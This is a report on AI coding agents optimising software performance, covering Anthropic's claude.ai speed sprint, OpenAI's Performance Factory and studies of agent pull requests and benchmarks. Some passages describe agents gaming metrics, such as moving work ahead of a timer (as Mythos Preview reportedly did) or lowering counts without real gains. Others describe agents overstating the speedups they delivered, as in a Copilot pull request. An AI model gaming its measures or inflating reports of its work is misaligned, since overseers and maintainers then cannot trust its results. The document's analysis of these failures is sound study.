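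Woolf reports total speedups of 2× to 20×, depending on the type of software, as newer models took over the work. These are Woolf's own measurements, and the agent wrote the UMAP benchmarks. Luu found current models poor at designing benchmarks, so the figures would be more convincing with a held-out set chosen by someone else.

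## Keeping claude.ai and ChatGPT fast in production

A website in daily use doesn't come with a benchmark like the ones Luu and Woolf could give their agents. Its speed depends on the user's computer and connection, the company's servers and what the user is trying to do, and its code changes constantly. Somebody has to decide what "fast" means before an agent can improve the site's speed, and at Anthropic a coding agent helped decide.

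In August 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks speeding up claude.ai and the Claude desktop app after users complained that they were slow. According to *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026), the engineers ran the project from a single Slack channel, with Claude taking part in every thread. They used an internal model roughly comparable to Opus 5.5.

The engineers began by giving Claude standing instructions to watch new releases for slowdowns, check whether the existing measurements were accurate and complete, fix the problems it noticed and propose larger projects. The published version of these instructions contains no numerical target. In it, the engineers also wrote that Claude should eventually become as autonomous as possible, but that full autonomy was not yet possible.

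### From a vague brief to thirteen measurements

The engineers asked Claude to find out what people do most, using data from the monitoring service Datadog. Claude identified four "user journeys" that together make up 95% of user activity: launching the app, starting a conversation, loading an old one and sending a message. These four journeys came to thirteen measurements because the website and the desktop app, and the different products within them, were counted separately.

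The team then added timing code until the thirteen measurements were directly comparable. Each one starts with a user's action, ends when the result is on the screen, and separates work done on the user's device from work done on Anthropic's servers.

The points where a timer starts and stops matter. If it starts when the server receives a request, the measurement excludes delay from a slow connection, although the user still has to wait. An agent could also appear to save half a second by moving work to just before the timer starts, much as Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's training task. Timing from the user's click to the visible result leaves much less room for this.

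The team started with about twenty hand-picked projects, and Claude estimated how many milliseconds each would save. The engineers added up these estimates to set a target for each measurement. They thought they could finish most of the projects in two weeks, but they hit twelve of the thirteen targets by the third day.

Such quick success suggests the targets were too low. They covered only the projects on the first list, and Claude soon found other ideas that grew into full projects. An agent that estimates its own future savings could also make its job easier by guessing low. Any underestimate mattered little here, because the engineers set new targets, asked Claude what they had not yet explored, and said they were open to "WACKY ideas". Liu and colleagues' circle-packing agent had likewise continued only after people told it that a better score was possible.

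OpenAI's engineers had also found that agents need something to measure. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote every line of code. Early progress was slow because the agent's environment was underspecified, which left the agent without the tools and structure to work towards high-level goals. The team later let Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change, with its own logs and timings. Requests such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms" then became tractable.

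### What made claude.ai faster

Several of the planned projects changed when work happens. Normally, a browser has to download and start the program behind claude.ai before the user can do anything. The team put a simple text box directly into the page, so people can start typing while the program loads. The website also began fetching a conversation when the user moved the pointer over its title, before they clicked.

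Other projects removed repeated work. The desktop app used to compile its main program at every launch and now loads a compiled version. The text box now stays in place when the user switches conversations, and the sidebar redraws 90% less often.

The table shows the 75th percentile of real users' waiting times on 13 and 27 August, meaning that three quarters of the recorded times were at or below these values. Claude Cowork is an agent like Claude Code, but for non-programming office work.

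| Journey | Product | 13 August | 27 August | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching | claude.ai website | 3,085 ms | 550 ms | 5.6× |
| | Desktop app | 6,310 ms | 3,328 ms | 1.9× |
| Starting a conversation | Chat, website | 416 ms | 273 ms | 1.5× |
| | Chat, desktop | 460 ms | 224 ms | 2.1× |
| | Claude Code, desktop | 837 ms | 347 ms | 2.4× |
| Loading a conversation | Chat, website | 1,557 ms | 646 ms | 2.4× |
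| | Chat, desktop | 1,353 ms | 488 ms | 2.8× |
| | Cowork, desktop | 2,566 ms | 728 ms | 3.5× |
| | Claude Code, desktop | 545 ms | 262 ms | 2.1× |
| Sending a message | Chat, website | 180 ms | 59 ms | 3.1× |
| | Chat, desktop | 140 ms | 64 ms | 2.2× |
| | Cowork, desktop | 928 ms | 48 ms | 19× |
| | Claude Code, desktop | 250 ms | 52 ms | 4.8× |

The geometric mean of the thirteen speedups is 3.1×, or 2.7× without sending a message in Cowork, and the median is 2.4×. The thirteen times add up to 18.6 seconds before the sprint and 7.1 seconds after it, a speedup of 2.6×.

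How much of the speedup a user notices depends on what they are doing. The figures for sending a message cover only the work done on the user's device. If the first words of an answer take another two seconds to arrive from the server, cutting the device's share from 180 to 59 milliseconds shortens the total wait by only about 6%.

The 5.6× speedup for launching the website is in the time until the user can type, so showing the text box early improves it even if the rest of the page loads no sooner. Users who came to ask a question do benefit, because they can start earlier. Those who want to reread an old conversation benefit less, and the 2.4× speedup for loading a conversation is a better guide for them.

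Wang and colleagues estimate that the sprint saves users tens of thousands of hours of waiting each day. Ten thousand hours is 36 million seconds, so even the low end is equivalent to making about 36 million actions a day one second faster.

These figures compare two dates, not people using the old and new versions on the same day, so a change in who was using claude.ai, or on what computers, would also affect them. Both dates were Thursdays, which rules out a difference between weekdays and weekends. A change in users or their computers might explain a few per cent, but is unlikely to explain a page loading five times faster within two weeks.

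### Counting work instead of timing it

Measurements from real users arrive slowly because the team has to release a change and then wait for enough people to use it. The engineers wanted Claude to test prototypes on its own for many hours, even overnight, so it needed a way to measure speed without users.

Timings on a test machine are noisy, so Attard asked whether they could instead count the instructions executed by JavaScript, the language that websites run in the browser. Eight minutes later, Claude replied that they could, at least for code that also runs outside a browser. It suggested Valgrind, a tool that can count every instruction a program executes, along with a setting that makes the JavaScript engine behave the same way each time. They could then compare the result of a single run with a stored baseline.

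Suppose a change makes a function 0.5% slower, and repeated timings have a standard deviation of 2%. An agent would need about 250 timings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the slower version executes 0.5% more instructions, and each version's instruction count is the same on every run, one run of each is enough.

Differences this small matter when a team makes thousands of changes. A hundred changes that each add 0.5% to the function's running time would together add about 65%, although no single change would stand out in the timings.

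With a repeatable count, an agent also gains nothing by measuring again. If the metric had been an instruction count, Mythos Preview's "grind" experiments on identical code would have produced the same number every time.

Claude could not offer instruction counts for code running in Chromium, the browser software on which Google Chrome is built. It proposed several other quantities that don't depend on the clock:

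- how often React, the library that draws the interface, updates the page after each user action
- how often the program calls each function
- how often the browser recalculates the position and style of what is on the page
- how many edits the program makes to the page's structure.

Suppose the sidebar lists 50 conversations and redraws them all whenever the user types a letter. Typing a 20-letter message then causes 1,000 redraws of conversation titles that change nothing, whether the computer is fast or slow. Such a count measures the unnecessary work exactly, while a timer might show only a slight delay that varies from run to run.

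All of these measures are substitutes for what users care about, and they can be misleading. Fetching a conversation when the user moves the pointer over its title shortens the wait after a click, but it adds work because some users never open the conversation. An agent that only minimised instructions would reject that change. It would also have little reason to show the text box early, since that barely affects the instruction count. Conversely, removing a million instructions doesn't make the page faster if they ran while it was waiting for the server anyway.

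An agent can also reduce a count without saving time. Combining ten small page updates into one large update cuts the number of updates by 90%, but the large one may take as long as the ten did. So a count that used to track waiting times well can stop doing so once an agent tries to lower it.

The team therefore checked the counts against the delays users experienced and kept only the counts that tracked those delays, according to *Speed as an engineering discipline, not a vibe* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on the sprint. claudenews would like to know how often the counts misled the team, which would help anyone who wants to copy the method. This matters less for the thirteen published results, because they are waiting times from real users.

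### What Claude did and what the engineers did

| Part of the work | Claude | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Analysed usage data and identified the four journeys | Asked for the analysis |
| Targets | Estimated what each project would save | Turned the estimates into targets and later replaced them |
| Tests without users | Suggested repeatable counts and built benchmarks | Asked for an alternative to timing and chose which counts to try |
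| Changes | Found bottlenecks and wrote improvements | Decided trade-offs and approved every change |
| Releases | Watched each one for slowdowns | Stayed responsible for what went in |

Claude thus helped write its own specification, with a large part in choosing the metric and the workload. In every benchmark described so far, people chose both before the agent started. The engineers could still reject any of Claude's suggestions, and their follow-up questions changed the direction of the work.

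Trade-offs are a good reason to keep people involved. If users move the pointer over five titles for every conversation they open, fetching a conversation whenever the pointer reaches its title sends the server five requests instead of one. Whether a shorter wait is worth the extra load depends on what servers cost and how busy they are. None of the thirteen measurements includes the extra load, so an agent that optimised only those numbers would always fetch early.

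claudenews is somewhat sceptical of giving Claude the main credit, since people set the targets and decided which gains counted, and suspects that a large part of the result came from having enough engineers and good measurements. Nobody ran the same sprint without an agent, so there is no way to divide the credit precisely. Loading compiled code and fetching data early are standard techniques, and a team of engineers who finally had two weeks to spend on speed would probably have achieved a good deal with the first twenty projects alone. Without agents, they would have struggled to produce anything like the same number of changes.

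### More than 3,000 changes without an incident

The team merged more than 3,000 changes during the sprint, over 200 a day. Wang and colleagues report no customer-facing incident or rollback (a return to an earlier version after a new one causes trouble). In the news report *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*, Pogorelec (2026) writes a little more cautiously that there were no "reported" rollbacks.

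This is a strong record if somebody would have noticed every incident. In that case, the risk per change was probably below one in a thousand, because at that risk, 3,000 independent changes would all go well only about 5% of the time.

Some faults take a while to notice. Anthropic has described an earlier bug that made Claude Code repeatedly drop parts of the model's reasoning from its requests. The changes that caused it had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests of single functions and of the whole program. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. Wang and colleagues published their account almost four weeks after the sprint ended, long enough for a similar bug to surface but not for every rare fault to do so.

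It is also unclear how much protection the approvals gave. At five minutes per change, 3,000 approvals would take 250 hours, or about three engineers working full time for the two weeks. Many of the changes may have been tiny and quick to check. But unless many people shared the work, reviewers can't have studied each change closely, and the tests and monitoring after each release must have caught much of what went wrong.

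### OpenAI's Performance Factory

During the sprint, Claude could look for improvements anywhere and drop an idea that didn't work. An agent has less freedom when it has to find out why a product has just become slower. In November 2026, OpenAI described the Performance Factory, a system in which Codex agents investigate such slowdowns in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's performance team had done this by hand for years and had built more than 30 tools for it, such as profilers for processor and memory use. Engineers first used Codex as an assistant they could ask why something had become slower. They later wrote down their method as a "skill", a set of instructions that tells the agent which tools to use and how to work through a slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns*, describes how a case now proceeds:

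1. An automatic alert reports that ChatGPT has become slower or less available, and a Codex agent opens a task.
2. The agent looks for the cause and records what it finds.
3. The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer decides whether to merge it.
4. After the fix goes live, another agent takes up the same task and checks whether performance is back to its baseline.

Before the agent starts on a fix, its diagnosis goes through what OpenAI calls adversarial review, which means looking for faults in it. A case may also wait hours or days for an engineer to read the proposal or for a new version to go live. The system stores the state of each task and wakes an agent when something changes, so no agent has to keep running in the meantime.

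In just over three months, the system handled about 17 investigations a day:

| Stage | Cases | Share of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | more than 1,700 | 100% |
| Root cause identified | more than 600 | about 35% |
| Fix proposed | about 400 | about 24% |
| Shipped fix that an agent influenced or matched | about 50 | about 3% |
| Agent's exact pull request shipped | about 15 | about 1% |

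The 600 root causes are the agents' own conclusions. OpenAI's staff checked 100 of them by hand and graded 70 as accurate. If those 100 were a random sample, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%. If 70% holds for all 600, the agents were right about roughly 420 causes and wrong about 180.

The 1,100 investigations that did not find a cause are not necessarily failures. A brief surge in traffic can trigger an alert and end before anyone looks, and some cases may still have been open when OpenAI counted. OpenAI also has no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the same slowdowns its engineers would have explained by themselves, or how quickly.

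### Why recovery is easier to check than the cause or the fix

Suppose ChatGPT's servers normally answer a certain kind of request in 300 milliseconds, and at two o'clock the response time rises to 450. The alert about the slowdown already contains the metric and the baseline, and real users supply the workload. To check for recovery, an agent only has to see whether the response time is back to about 300 milliseconds.

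Finding the cause is harder because many things happen at once. Twenty code changes may have gone live in the hour before the alert, while traffic was rising and a database was getting fuller. An agent can easily find a change from about the right time that looks slow, and write a convincing explanation of how it caused the slowdown.

Adversarial review helps here by testing what else would have to be true if an explanation were correct. If the suspected change is to blame, servers that still run the old version should not have slowed down. If they slowed down just as much, the explanation is wrong. A reviewer can check this in the data, whereas rereading the explanation mostly shows whether it sounds plausible.

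In October, OpenAI described how its engineers use Ultrafast, a high-speed mode of Codex, to investigate several possible causes of an incident at once. In these investigations, the engineer leads and Codex assists.

Even after the team finds the right cause, there may be several ways to get back to 300 milliseconds. Suppose a new feature makes an extra database query for every request. The team could remove the feature, which would disappoint the people who wanted it, or add more servers, which cost money. It could also store the query's results and reuse them, but they may be out of date. Rewriting the query may be the best solution, but the new query could return slightly different results.

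All four would pass the recovery check, so it can't help in choosing between them. The alert specifies how fast the system should be, but not what the system must still do or how much complexity and cost the team will accept for that speed.

A drop in latency after a fix doesn't prove that the fix worked. If traffic falls in the evening, latency may return to 300 milliseconds by itself, and a useless change deployed at six o'clock would appear to have solved the problem. To rule this out, the agent would have to check again during the next busy period or compare servers with and without the change.

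OpenAI similarly reports that "getting fixes right has been harder than finding the cause". Some of the agents' proposals were more complicated than necessary, and others caused new problems.

### What happened to 400 proposed fixes

About one in eight of the proposed fixes influenced or matched a fix that shipped, and about one in 27 shipped exactly as the agent wrote it. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since an engineer may have solved the problem before reading the proposal, or several alerts may have had the same cause and needed only one fix. But a match doesn't show that the agent helped, because the engineer could have found the same fix independently.

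Engineers also spend time on proposals they don't use. At 20 minutes each, 400 proposals take 133 hours, or almost three hours for each of the 50 fixes that shipped. That could still be worthwhile, since a correct diagnosis saves time even when the engineer writes a different fix. But if 30% of the diagnoses are wrong, engineers have to check each one before relying on it.

The two companies counted different things and set different tasks, so their figures don't show that Claude is far better at this than Codex. Anthropic's 3,000 changes include only those that engineers merged, while OpenAI counted every case from the first alert, including those that produced no useful result. Claude could make any safe improvement in the sprint, but each of OpenAI's agents had to explain and fix one particular slowdown.

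Both companies also sell the agents they describe, which gives them a reason to present the results well. OpenAI's figures are more persuasive on this point because some are unflattering. For example, only about 15 of Codex's 400 fixes shipped unchanged.

An engineer must approve every fix to ChatGPT before it goes live. Lopopolo's team, also at OpenAI, made human review optional for its internal product and left most reviewing to other agents. The team reasoned that, with so many changes arriving, waiting for review would take more time than correcting mistakes later. That product had hundreds of users, all either at OpenAI or testing it by arrangement, whereas a bad fix to ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone corrects it.

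## Changes that pass their tests but are not merged

Engineers had to approve every change to claude.ai and ChatGPT, even when its tests had passed. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often test results differ from human reviewers' decisions. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass their tests.

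The pull requests were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark with 500 tasks. Each task starts from an issue, which is a written report of a bug or missing feature in a real GitHub project. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix. A program grades the agent's patch with hidden tests taken from the original fix. Most of the tasks are ordinary bug fixes, not optimisations, but maintainers review both in the same way.

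### What the maintainers decided

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing framework). Together they covered 95 of the 500 tasks. The 296 patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as usual, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR asked them not to object to missing tests, because it had not prompted the agents to write proper ones.

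Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Merge rates averaged 35 points below the test scores, or 24 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58 patches per 100 tasks passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23, which the adjustment raises to 34. The maintainers therefore turned down about 60% of the passing patches, or about 40% after the adjustment. The adjusted figure is a little less than METR's "roughly half".

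The 68% comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 15 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%, so its size is uncertain, but there is a gap across the whole range.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. These estimates are less stable than the merge rates because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length.

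### Why they turned patches down

METR sorted most of the rejections into three kinds by their main problem:

- core functionality: the patch did not fix the issue, or had bugs
- breaking other code: the patch fixed the issue but damaged something else in the project
- code quality: the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

The first two kinds are errors that the tests missed because of the test oracle problem, and better tests could catch many of them. In the third kind, however, the program may do exactly what the issue asked for.

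The mix of failure types varied by model. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly any more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much weaker. Two agents with the same test score can therefore leave a maintainer with different amounts of work.

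### One attempt and no feedback

The comparison was arguably unfair to the agents, which had one attempt, while the human patches in the study were final versions that projects had already accepted. A human contributor usually submits a patch, reads the maintainer's comments and revises it. METR makes the same point and does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what agents can do. It expects that better prompts and feedback could solve many of the remaining problems.

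In practice, changes made with coding agents are often revised before they are merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that people had produced with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of them, roughly 46% as first submitted and another 38% after revision. People chose which of these requests to submit, so the figures are not directly comparable with METR's.

In an earlier study in August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The model passed the original contributors' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the resulting pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge.

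Four of those 15 had passed every test. None of the four added adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish such a patch, while the original contributors had spent 1.3 hours per task. The patches could still save time, as long as reading one took less than about 50 minutes.

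### Newer models and stricter criteria

All of these models are at least a year old. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, applies similar standards to models from 2026. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers define what "mergeable" means in their own projects, and each task takes 40 hours to prepare. Grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* summarises as correct behaviour, no damage to existing features, clean style and respect for the project's conventions.

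A patch gets partial credit for the criteria it meets, but scores zero if it fails any the maintainer considers essential. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) added new tasks, including performance optimisation, and made the criteria stricter.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
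| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

These scores show that strong recent models still miss many of the things maintainers ask for. They can't show how much agents have improved since 2025, because they are not merge rates and the tasks are harder than METR's. The stricter version also separates the models more clearly. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were 7 points apart on version 1.1 and 19 points apart on version 2.0.

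### Tests that reject good solutions

Tests can also reject correct code. Suppose an issue asks for a function that lists slow database queries but doesn't specify its name. The original contributor named it `slow_queries`, and the hidden tests use that name. An agent that writes a correct function named `find_slow_queries` fails every test.

In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported many such faults in SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified but built in much the same way. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with Codex agents judged 200 of these broken, and panels of five software engineers who checked the same tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks overall were broken.

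The faults fell into four groups:

- The tests demand details of one particular solution, as in the `slow_queries` example.
- The task description leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- The description points the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI attributes the faults to the original purpose of these pull requests. A contributor writes tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and has no reason to allow for every other solution. The issue, the final code and the tests may therefore not form a coherent task for someone who did not see that discussion.

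Leading models had already scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks. Models probably also passed some tests with unstated requirements, either by guessing the requirements or by having seen the public solution in training. A high score can therefore be partly undeserved even though some of the benchmark's tests are too strict.

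OpenAI found fundamental design and contamination problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used. Contamination means that the tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation.

Overly strict tests don't explain METR's result, however. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one issue, and correcting for this barely changed the merge rates.

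The usual way to check a test is to confirm that it fails on the broken program and passes on the reference solution. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that a test can meet both conditions and still accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. Their benchmark evaluates tests by running them on 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks. This requires many attempts at the same task, which are common for benchmarks but rare for everyday requests.

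Performance tests can also be too specific. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the software GitButler in which the agent Copilot stored the user's name and email address to avoid looking them up repeatedly. Copilot's own test requests the name twice and requires exactly one lookup. A benchmark that used this as a hidden test could reject a program that fetched the name and address in advance with two lookups, even if the page appeared just as quickly.

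### Performance pull requests by agents and by people

Agents now submit many performance improvements to real projects, outside the controlled conditions of benchmarks. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, from October 2026, compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. The requests date from December 2024 to June 2026, with equal numbers from each group in every week. The researchers excluded human requests that showed signs of AI help.

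| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5 hours | 19 hours |
| Median number of changed lines | 130.5 | 81 |
| Gave evidence of an improvement | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of these, relied mainly on a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of these, relied mainly on reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of these, gave a performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Reasoning about the code means, for example, explaining that a loop now runs once instead of a thousand times. This can be convincing, but it can't show whether the loop took a noticeable share of the running time before the change.

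During the study, agents came to rely on benchmarks about as often as people did. In the second quarter of 2025, 31.6% of the agents' requests with evidence relied mainly on a benchmark, compared with 49.4% of the people's. A year later, the shares were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for people.

In both groups, about half of the requests with evidence contained no performance figure. Of all requests, including those without evidence, only about 42% contained a figure that a maintainer could check. Reports of side effects were even rarer. Storing results for reuse normally increases memory use, but only 17 of the 96 requests that reported a speed gain from doing so also reported higher memory use.

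The researchers read the pull requests but did not run the code. Like a maintainer who has only the text of a pull request, they can't tell whether agents now measure more carefully or have only learned to imitate the format of a benchmark report.

### Why merge rates don't measure quality

The same change can go unmerged when an agent submits it and be merged when a person does, so we can't conclude from the 54.4% and 73.3% that people's optimisations are better. In the project crewAI, Devin submitted a pull request to delete two lines that it said duplicated text in a prompt. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it after eight days because of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer submitted a pull request deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

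Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes submitted by six agents up to October 2025 and found that the circumstances of a fix predict merging better than its content does. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier pull requests by agents merged 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% in projects that had merged over 90%. After accounting for such circumstances, they found no detectable difference in merging based on the cause of the slowdown, the presence of tests or the presence of a measurement. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, which covers 40,214 pull requests of all kinds, that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on merging, for both people and agents.

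Acceptance rates also depend on who can merge the fix. Codex opens pull requests under its user's account, and in 81% of the merged cases that user also merged the fix. Devin has its own account, so somebody else has to merge its work. Projects accepted 73% of Codex's fixes and 30% of Devin's, but the gap partly reflects whether people were judging their own agent's work or a stranger's.

The same difference exists between agents and people. In five projects that received many pull requests from both, 41% of agents' requests were successful, compared with 80% of people's. But people often merged their own requests without anyone else's approval. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. The October 2026 comparison did not match its two groups by project or by merging rules, so self-merging may explain part of its 19-point gap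 too.

Readers can often learn little about a patch from its rejection. Qi and colleagues found that nobody gave a reason in 61% of the rejections they read, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 3%.

A merge doesn't prove much either. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed the old and new versions 12 times each on workloads of three sizes. On the largest workload:

- 18 fixes delivered an improvement and, where they had claimed a figure, reached it
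- 3 made the program faster, but by less than they had claimed
- 9 made no significant difference or made the program slower.

Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In one Java library, a fix replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new search was 4.8× faster on 600 entries and 9% slower on four. But it could miss an entry if the user had added the entries in descending order, and the project later had to repair it.

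The fixes' own tests rarely helped show whether the new code was faster. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on it. That is normal for a test of correct behaviour, but a test that passes on both versions can't show that the new one is faster. One performance test, from a rejected fix to the build tool Rsbuild, allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in about 41 microseconds, so the program could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

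The researchers chose these 30 fixes from programs they could build and time reliably, not at random, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. They also timed 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and only six of those claims held up. But they chose and tested the two groups differently, so the results don't show whether maintainers are good at picking the fixes that work.

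### What maintainers want but seldom write down

The issue or performance target usually describes only what should change. Maintainers also care about how the change is written and what problems it may cause later. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists several ways a patch that passes its tests can disappoint them. It can duplicate existing logic, add needless complexity, depend on fragile assumptions or use more computing resources.

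**Readability.** In the fixes Qi and colleagues studied, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the typical merged fix and 15% in the typical rejected one. The difference held within individual agents and projects. Fixes that replace slow code seem more likely to be merged than fixes that add new code around it.

The researchers also gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and the model wasn't told which was which. It preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, mostly because that fix was easier to read, had more modest claims or added fewer new mechanisms. The model may have memorized some of these public pull requests, and some merged fixes may have been tidier because a reviewer had already asked for changes. Still, merged and rejected fixes seem to differ in visible ways that tests don't measure.

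**Project conventions.** GitButler's maintainer took less than 90 minutes to close Copilot's pull request, which stored user names, because "the query system has caching built in". Copilot had written a second storage system alongside the existing one. Even if the new code worked perfectly, developers could have two places to check when a user's name was out of date.

Some conventions protect people outside the project. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark of 303 tasks based on requirements that maintainers raised during review, gives the example of a change that removes extra fields from a program's output. One test checks that the fields are gone, and another checks that software written for the old format can still read the new output. A patch can pass the first test and fail the second, and the person who asked for the change may not have thought to mention the old software.

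**Scope.** Maintainers generally want to review one change at a time. Of the agents' fixes that touched several source files, 7% combined the optimisation with unrelated work and another 11% included clutter such as reformatted or generated files. In one case, Devin improved a single file of a calendar plugin but also submitted three generated files. A reviewer has to check all four to be sure that only one matters.

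Someone has to maintain new code for years, so a small gain may not justify a large change. Copilot once proposed a cache for frequently used data in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim. The change added 123 lines across ten files. When a reviewer asked how much time it would save in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request was closed four hours after it was opened.

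By contrast, a maintainer of Microsoft's ASP.NET Core accepted a Copilot fix without a benchmark. The fix avoided creating two lists for every parameter, adding 21 lines and deleting 16 in a single file. The maintainer noted that no benchmark existed for this code but found the change straightforward to review. A maintainer risks little by accepting an unmeasured change that is this small and clearly removes work.

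A project can put some of these expectations, such as formatting rules or limits on which files may change, into its instructions or check them with a script. Others depend on facts that only the maintainer knows. In the monitoring tool Thoth, Copilot postponed loading some large libraries until the program received its first start command, and reported that the initial loading time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", meaning that every session sends that command, so users would have waited just as long, slightly later.

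## What agents do with an incomplete request

Maintainers sometimes reject a working patch because it doesn't meet a requirement nobody wrote down. An agent that receives an incomplete request can look for the missing information in the project, ask the user, or guess. Researchers have studied this choice by giving agents the same coding task with and without key information.

These tasks are underspecified, meaning that several results fit the request but the person would accept only some of them. This is a separate problem from length, since a task can take weeks and still leave the agent almost nothing to guess.

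### Weeks of work with an exact specification

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that METR co-developed, has agents rebuild 25 existing programs, such as Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run any number of times, but it can't see the original source code or use the internet. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. On average, 34% of a task's tests are hidden from the agent.

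The specification is nearly complete because the agent can run the original program. If the documentation doesn't explain what a command does with an empty file, the agent can run the original on one and copy the result.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they did not solve the task. The test they failed covers a rare case in a command for changing dates.

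Agents still struggle with longer tasks. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Models have improved quickly, though. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

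The models had probably seen some of the original source code in training. But they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

In January 2025, Woolf repeatedly told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "write better code". The Python code got faster, but the model also added many useless features. The request didn't rule these out, since "better" could mean having more features.

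### Shortened bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an early controlled experiment on missing information. A language model shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked with the full issue, the short one, or the short one and a simulated user who had read the full version.

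When the prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its full-issue rate. When the prompt didn't require questions, the models almost never asked any.

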